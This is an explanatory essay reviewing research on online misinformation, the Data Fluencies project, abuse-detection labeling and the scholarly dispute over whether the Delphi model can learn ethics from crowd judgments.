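Rogers and Koronska (2026), in *Post-Truth Spaces*, mapped which sources on Moldovan Facebook shared the same links about the war in Ukraine, and found that the least trustworthy groups had little influence. Using data from March 2023, they divided the sources into eight clusters. They called three clusters "post-truth" because known spreaders of disinformation or accounts with unclear owners dominated them. They measured influence by betweenness, which is higher for a cluster that lies on more of the shortest paths between others. The post-truth clusters scored between 11 and 76, while mainstream media scored 1,799. A "borderline" cluster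 that mixed problematic sources with more ordinary ones had the highest score, 2,567.

Betweenness describes a cluster's position in a network, so it does not show how many people read the posts or believed them. Authenticity in this study mostly means that researchers can identify who runs an account, not that a story feels true. Rogers and Koronska designed the method to give fact-checkers leads, and the result is useful for that purpose because it suggests that they should watch borderline sources as well as obvious offenders.

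In *Repetition, Rumination, and Determinism*, Bimo (2026) argues that repetition matters more in QAnon than the speed of spread, which researchers often use to explain misinformation. QAnon's followers believe that Donald Trump is fighting a secret ring of child abusers. Bimo twice read all 4,966 posts attributed to Q, the movement's anonymous source. Q typically asks leading questions, makes a vague prediction and tells readers to go back to earlier posts. One post contained only the name of the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. When she later fell and broke three ribs, followers took the post as proof that Q had predicted the fall. Clear predictions, such as that Hillary Clinton would be arrested in 2017, failed, but Q kept making new ones and sending readers back to old posts.

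Bimo argues that this slow, shared routine turns readers into a community, which could plausibly explain how a movement survives failed predictions. However, the archive she used leaves out the replies to Q's posts, so she can show what Q asked of followers but not how many complied or why they stayed.

Shared culture plays a more direct role in *IYKYK* ("if you know, you know"; Nguyễn, Le and Moran, 2026), which studied six YouTube channels for the Vietnamese diaspora and presented three in detail. It found that hosts signal trustworthiness through culture as well as through the conventions of television news. One presenter wears a traditional dress behind a news desk. Another greets viewers as aunts, uncles, brothers and sisters, and presents the war in Ukraine as part of a struggle against communism that many refugees remember from Vietnam. A third displays the South Vietnamese flag beside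 the American one.

Nguyễn and colleagues argue that such signals build trust whether or not the information is accurate. However, they chose the channels partly from leads about repeat spreaders of misinformation, and did not compare them with accurate channels that use the same signals. Language may also explain some of the trust. The third host translates English articles on screen and then comments on them. Viewers who cannot read English depend on him for the articles' content and cannot easily check it.

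*Authentic Expertise* (O’Meara, Morales and Hodson, 2026) gives the clearest account of how authenticity might help misinformation, though the people it studied were trying to avoid spreading it. The researchers invited 48 influencers who post about cancer and interviewed the 12 who accepted. They had between 1,600 and 170,000 followers, and 11 were women. Many protected themselves from error by speaking only from personal experience. One, Kelly, said of her videos that "it can't be a misconception if that's what I personally experienced". Others reminded followers that they were not doctors, or admitted mistakes quickly. One who works in medicine thought these admissions earned her more respect.

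O'Meara and colleagues call this "authentic expertise", meaning authority that comes from being open about one's own life and limits. They worry that it frees speakers from responsibility for accuracy, and that disclaimers may make followers trust the speakers more. The interviews support the first concern better than the second, because the team left the effect on followers to future research. Some influencers also took care to get facts right, consulting oncologists or checking trusted websites before posting.

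One interview shows why accuracy alone may not be enough. Kim's only symptom had been a lump. When followers asked how she had discovered her cancer, she realized that a truthful answer might reassure viewers who had other symptoms, so she researched those symptoms and included them in her video. If she had described only the lump, a fact-checker would have found nothing false in the video, but a viewer without a lump might still have put off seeing a doctor.

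## What are data fluencies, and how do humanities scholars and data scientists work together?

The news study combined theories of authenticity with statistics on how often coders agreed. The Data Fluencies project brings the same mix of disciplines to teaching, art and software. "Data fluencies" is the institute's term for the ability to question, reshape and create with data, as well as read it.

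Roopa Vasudevan, an artist and communication scholar who helps lead the project, distinguishes data fluency from data literacy in Or Gallery's booklet for its 2025 exhibition. Data literacy usually means understanding how companies, governments and researchers collect, analyze and use data. Vasudevan objects that literacy lessons often stop at decisions other people have already made, "as if our technologies are a foregone conclusion". Fluency includes the ability to change what exists. The Digital Democracies Institute's *Teaching Data Fluencies*, a website for teachers, similarly describes fluencies as ways of telling complex stories about a world full of data.

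A data literacy class could teach Instagram users that the app records their reactions and uses them to choose what they see next. The project's Image-Affect tool lets them make a different record. Affect means feeling and its intensity, which platforms provoke, measure and profit from. Participants look at images that Instagram has recommended and enter what they feel. The tool gives each feeling a color and draws a line whose length shows its strength. For the exhibition, a group of six that included Anthony Burton and Ganaele Langlois turned anonymous entries into three large drawings. They placed computer-generated descriptions of the same images beside the drawings, so visitors could compare what a model detected in a picture with what people had felt.

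The drawings keep details that a like leaves out, such as mixed feelings about one picture. But participants still have to turn their feelings into measurements, and Instagram still chooses the images. The purpose of the record changes, because people can use it to reflect on their feed, not only to supply it with data.

Caroline Sinders, one of the exhibition's six artists, applies the idea to AI. In *Feminist Data Set*, visitors fill in worksheets to help create a data set that Sinders plans to use to train an algorithm. Sinders began the work in 2017, five years before the project received its grant, which supports Vasudevan's view that artists and scholars were already working on the same problems separately. Vasudevan adds that generative AI has made the discussion more urgent because it raises questions about intellectual property, consent and automation.

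The difference between data fluencies and data literacy is partly in the name. Alvarado Rojas, a researcher at the University of Southern California, interviewed 14 people who build civic technology, mostly in India and the United States. The resulting article uses "data literacy" for what they do, including "data patchworking" and communicating in several media. Since these people make things with data, Vasudevan's criticism applies to narrow courses in data literacy, not to everything called data literacy.

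### What the Mellon grant paid for

In 2022, the Mellon Foundation gave the project C$6.22 million for three years, far more than Chun's group had raised from all sources before it became an institute. The partners Simon Fraser University named were the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, York University in Canada, and Emerson College, the University of Kentucky and the University of Southern California in the United States. The Social Science Research Council also took part. The plan was to connect groups that rarely meet, such as people who teach data through art and people who design data science courses.

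Mann, who worked for Chun but not on this project, describes four strands of work:

- combining qualitative and quantitative methods to study what being online is like, and how disinformation silences some people
- checking whether machine learning programs for moderating hate, bias and misinformation solve the problem they are meant to solve
- examining whose voices digital spaces favor
- creating courses, research workshops and dissertation fellowships.

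The last strand is the easiest to trace. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC) runs the dissertation grants and workshops, and Or Gallery's booklet covers much of the rest.

| Output | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Courses and teaching materials | Creative exercises with data, some of them collected in a zine, *Moments with Data* |
| Dissertation grants | Support for doctoral research on public-interest technology, data governance and digital culture |
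| Research workshops | Feedback for scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and help in reaching wider audiences |
| Public Night School | Workshops and playful tools for residents, especially young people |
| Exhibitions | Shows in Boston, Vancouver and Lexington, Kentucky, between April and July 2025 |
| Software | The Image-Affect tool |

The Digital Democracies Institute also reported on a series of talks and on a symposium, *Querying AI*, about how AI affects research and society.

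These materials describe what the project offered but don't measure what anyone learned. The zine's makers chose which moments to present as their "most impactful." Attendance figures would also help, since the project wanted to reach people who are usually left out of discussions of technology. In June 2025, the night school scheduled four workshops at Vancouver's central library, all on Friday afternoons, when many students and working people are busy.

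A useful evaluation would compare students from a fluency course with students from an ordinary data literacy course. Both groups could identify what an unfamiliar data set leaves out and design a better one, and assessors who did not know which course each student had taken could grade the results. If the fluency students did better only on the design task, that would still support the project's main claim.

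The booklet describes the exhibitions as the culmination of three years of work, which matches the length of the grant. Some of that work seems to have continued in the institute's newer project on imaginative methods, since Gillian Russell, who led the night school, co-founded a lab for such methods.

### Who decides what counts as abuse?

The institute began working with computer scientists before the Mellon grant. From Hate to Agonism was a Canadian-British project to detect abusive language and help turn hostile exchanges into democratic argument. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analysis at the University of Sheffield, led the British side, and Chun led the Canadian side with her grant from the UK-Canada AI Initiative. They planned for the project to run for 36 months from February 2020.

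The staffing plan in Simon Fraser University's founding application for the institute lists the four team members at Sheffield under natural sciences and engineering, and the four in Canada under social sciences and humanities. The group in Canada was to contribute about 85 of the team's 142 weekly hours, so its role was more than advisory.

The plan placed one of the four, the postdoctoral researcher Zeerak Talat (then Zeerak Waseem), in a school of communication. Talat also knew the technical field, as a specialist in abuse detection. *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024) cites Talat's Sheffield thesis on abuse detection and marginalization and a paper Talat co-wrote on "the Illusion of Objectivity" in language technology.

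An abuse detector usually learns from posts that people have labeled as abusive or acceptable, finding which features of the text predict the label. Whoever writes the instructions and chooses the labelers therefore helps decide what the software will treat as abuse. If two of three labelers call a post abusive and engineers keep only the majority label, the training data no longer shows that anyone disagreed. In the news study, the institute's researchers kept the disagreements because they wanted to learn from them.

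More careful labeling cannot settle every case, because the meaning of an insult depends on who uses it against whom. Udupa (2023) notes in *Extreme speech* that people also use derogatory language to "speak back to power". For example, a refugee who insults a minister may be protesting, while a crowd that uses the same insult against a refugee is bullying.

Some data sets are meant to record this context. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes one that records which group a post targets and whether its author belongs to that group. To use such information, a platform would have to know or guess its users' identities. That could make moderation fairer, but it would also encourage the sorting of people that Chun wants to reduce.

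The goal of agonism makes the task harder still, because opponents who accept each other as legitimate can be furious with each other. "Your policy is a disgrace" is rude but compatible with the other person's right to take part in the argument. "People like you should not be allowed to vote" denies that right without using an insulting word. A filter that looked for rude words would wrongly remove the first sentence and miss the second. This is a good reason to develop counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hostility without deleting it.

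It is unclear whether the team released the open-source counter-speech system the institute promised. Without the software or results from using it, outsiders cannot judge whether it made exchanges more democratic.

### Should a machine learn ethics from a crowd?

At the institute, Talat also worked on the broader question of whether a machine can learn moral judgment from many people's opinions. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that it cannot. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), a version published in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference, lists Talat's affiliation as the Digital Democracies Institute. The co-authors worked at New York University, Cambridge, ETH Zürich and Facebook.

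Their target was Delphi, a model that Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington trained on 1.7 million examples of moral judgments about everyday situations. A user describes an action and Delphi returns a short verdict. For example, it labels helping a friend as good but helping a friend spread fake news as bad. In tests, Delphi gave the expected answer 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 without examples and 82.8% for GPT-3 with 30.

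These scores measure agreement with the people who supplied and checked the judgments, and Talat and colleagues begin with this point. They use the statistician Francis Galton's 1907 report of a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average came very close. They call it a category error to treat moral questions the same way, because moral answers can't be checked on a scale as an ox's weight can. Majorities have defended slavery and still hold prejudices against Roma in parts of Europe.

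They also reject the description of Delphi as a model of what people believe, because telling a user that a new action is wrong is saying how people ought to behave. This creates a conflict within the project, since a survey of moral opinion should include people who disagree, but a model that returns one verdict can't show their disagreement. The labelers whose backgrounds are known were also mostly white and American.

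Finally, Talat and colleagues ask who is responsible for the verdicts. Societies change their moral views through argument, but nobody can argue with Delphi, and the people who labeled the examples have no control over how it uses their labels. Talat and colleagues call this "populism without democracy". Chun makes a related complaint that algorithmic remedies for misinformation often "automate, rather than learn from, past mistakes".

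As an alternative, Talat and colleagues suggest treating AI like a car. A seat belt protects people without understanding ethics, and engineers can likewise add specific safeguards while people make the moral decisions. This proposal was easier to accept in 2021 than it is now that AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision. These agents meet situations that no specific safeguard was designed for, so they probably need some general ability to recognize harm. For the same reason, the question of who is responsible for their decisions has become more urgent.

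### How Delphi's makers replied

In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues answer Talat's team by name. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them. They oppose using Delphi to make real decisions, though they admit that people might treat it as an authority.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the survey breaks its results down by country or region, whereas Delphi outputs only "It's wrong". A model that reported what share of a specific population condemned an action would be much closer to a survey. Jiang and colleagues also list later studies that used Delphi to align software agents with social norms in interactive stories and to help detect unsafe dialogue. Such systems use a description of common opinion to guide what the software should do, as Talat and colleagues had warned.

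Jiang and colleagues have a better answer to the charge of inconsistency. Moral philosophers often begin with conflicting intuitions and work toward consistent principles. In the method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, people adjust their principles and judgments to fit each other until the two agree. Conflicting data can therefore be a legitimate starting point. But Delphi learns from the judgments without working through the conflicts, so it carries out only the beginning of Rawls's method.

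Jiang and colleagues largely accept this limit. They write that a model trained on common opinion also needs outside guarantees of equality, and they tested Delphi against one such standard by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities. This produced about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to agree with 1.3% of all the statements and 6.07% of those about identities based on wealth or class. The team then collected new labels for 78,131 questions that the public had put to Delphi, many of them about gender, race or other identities. After retraining, the error rates fell to 0.68% overall and 2.02% for wealth and class.

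This shows that better-chosen examples can reduce a known bias. Someone still has to choose the standard, and the test covers only the rights and groups on the list. Jiang and colleagues themselves also report that Delphi wrongly classified genocide as "okay" if it created jobs.

They reply to the point about the ox that, if objective moral truths exist, averaging many judgments might approach them, just as averaging many guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar. They do not commit to this view. Averaging would work only if people's mistakes pointed in different directions, because it cannot remove a mistake that most people share, as in Talat's examples of slavery and prejudice.

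### Does joint work change the systems people use?

The dispute over Delphi shows the value of working across disciplines. A higher accuracy score could not have answered the objection about majorities, because accuracy was measured against the majority's answers. Showing what the score left out required an argument from outside engineering. The critics needed technical knowledge just as much, since they had to understand how the model learned before they could explain what its verdicts meant.

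The Delphi team also seems to have come to value such advice. Talat and colleagues had complained that the original paper represented almost exclusively the views of computer scientists, and they called for teams with expertise in ethics. The revised version adds a section on objections and a new co-author, the philosopher Regina Rini. The critique may have contributed to these changes, but so may the wider public reaction, since people had by then sent Delphi more than four million queries.

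The research continued after the critique. *Practising responsibility* (2025) cites a later version of the Delphi study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Changing how researchers present a model is a real effect, but it is very different from changing how a social media company moderates posts. Companies seldom explain why they change their moderation systems, so the influence of even a successful academic argument could be hard to trace.

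Chun has a partial answer to this difficulty. When the university announced the Mellon grant, she said that fairer algorithms were not enough and she wanted diverse and engaged publics to shape how people use technology. She told Mann that the internet is a "trash fire" partly because people have looked for technical solutions to political and social problems. By that standard, a workshop that helped people demand something different could succeed even if no company changed its code.

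That is a reasonable goal, but the institute also set a technical one. In its founding application, it promised software prototypes to displace fake news and combat abusive language, which researchers can test. With a working counter-speech system, they could randomly assign hostile conversations to receive a reply from the system, a reply from a human moderator or no reply. People with different politics could then judge, without knowing the source of each reply, whether the opponents had begun to answer each other's arguments. Computer scientists could build the system, but they would need political theorists to help define a better argument.
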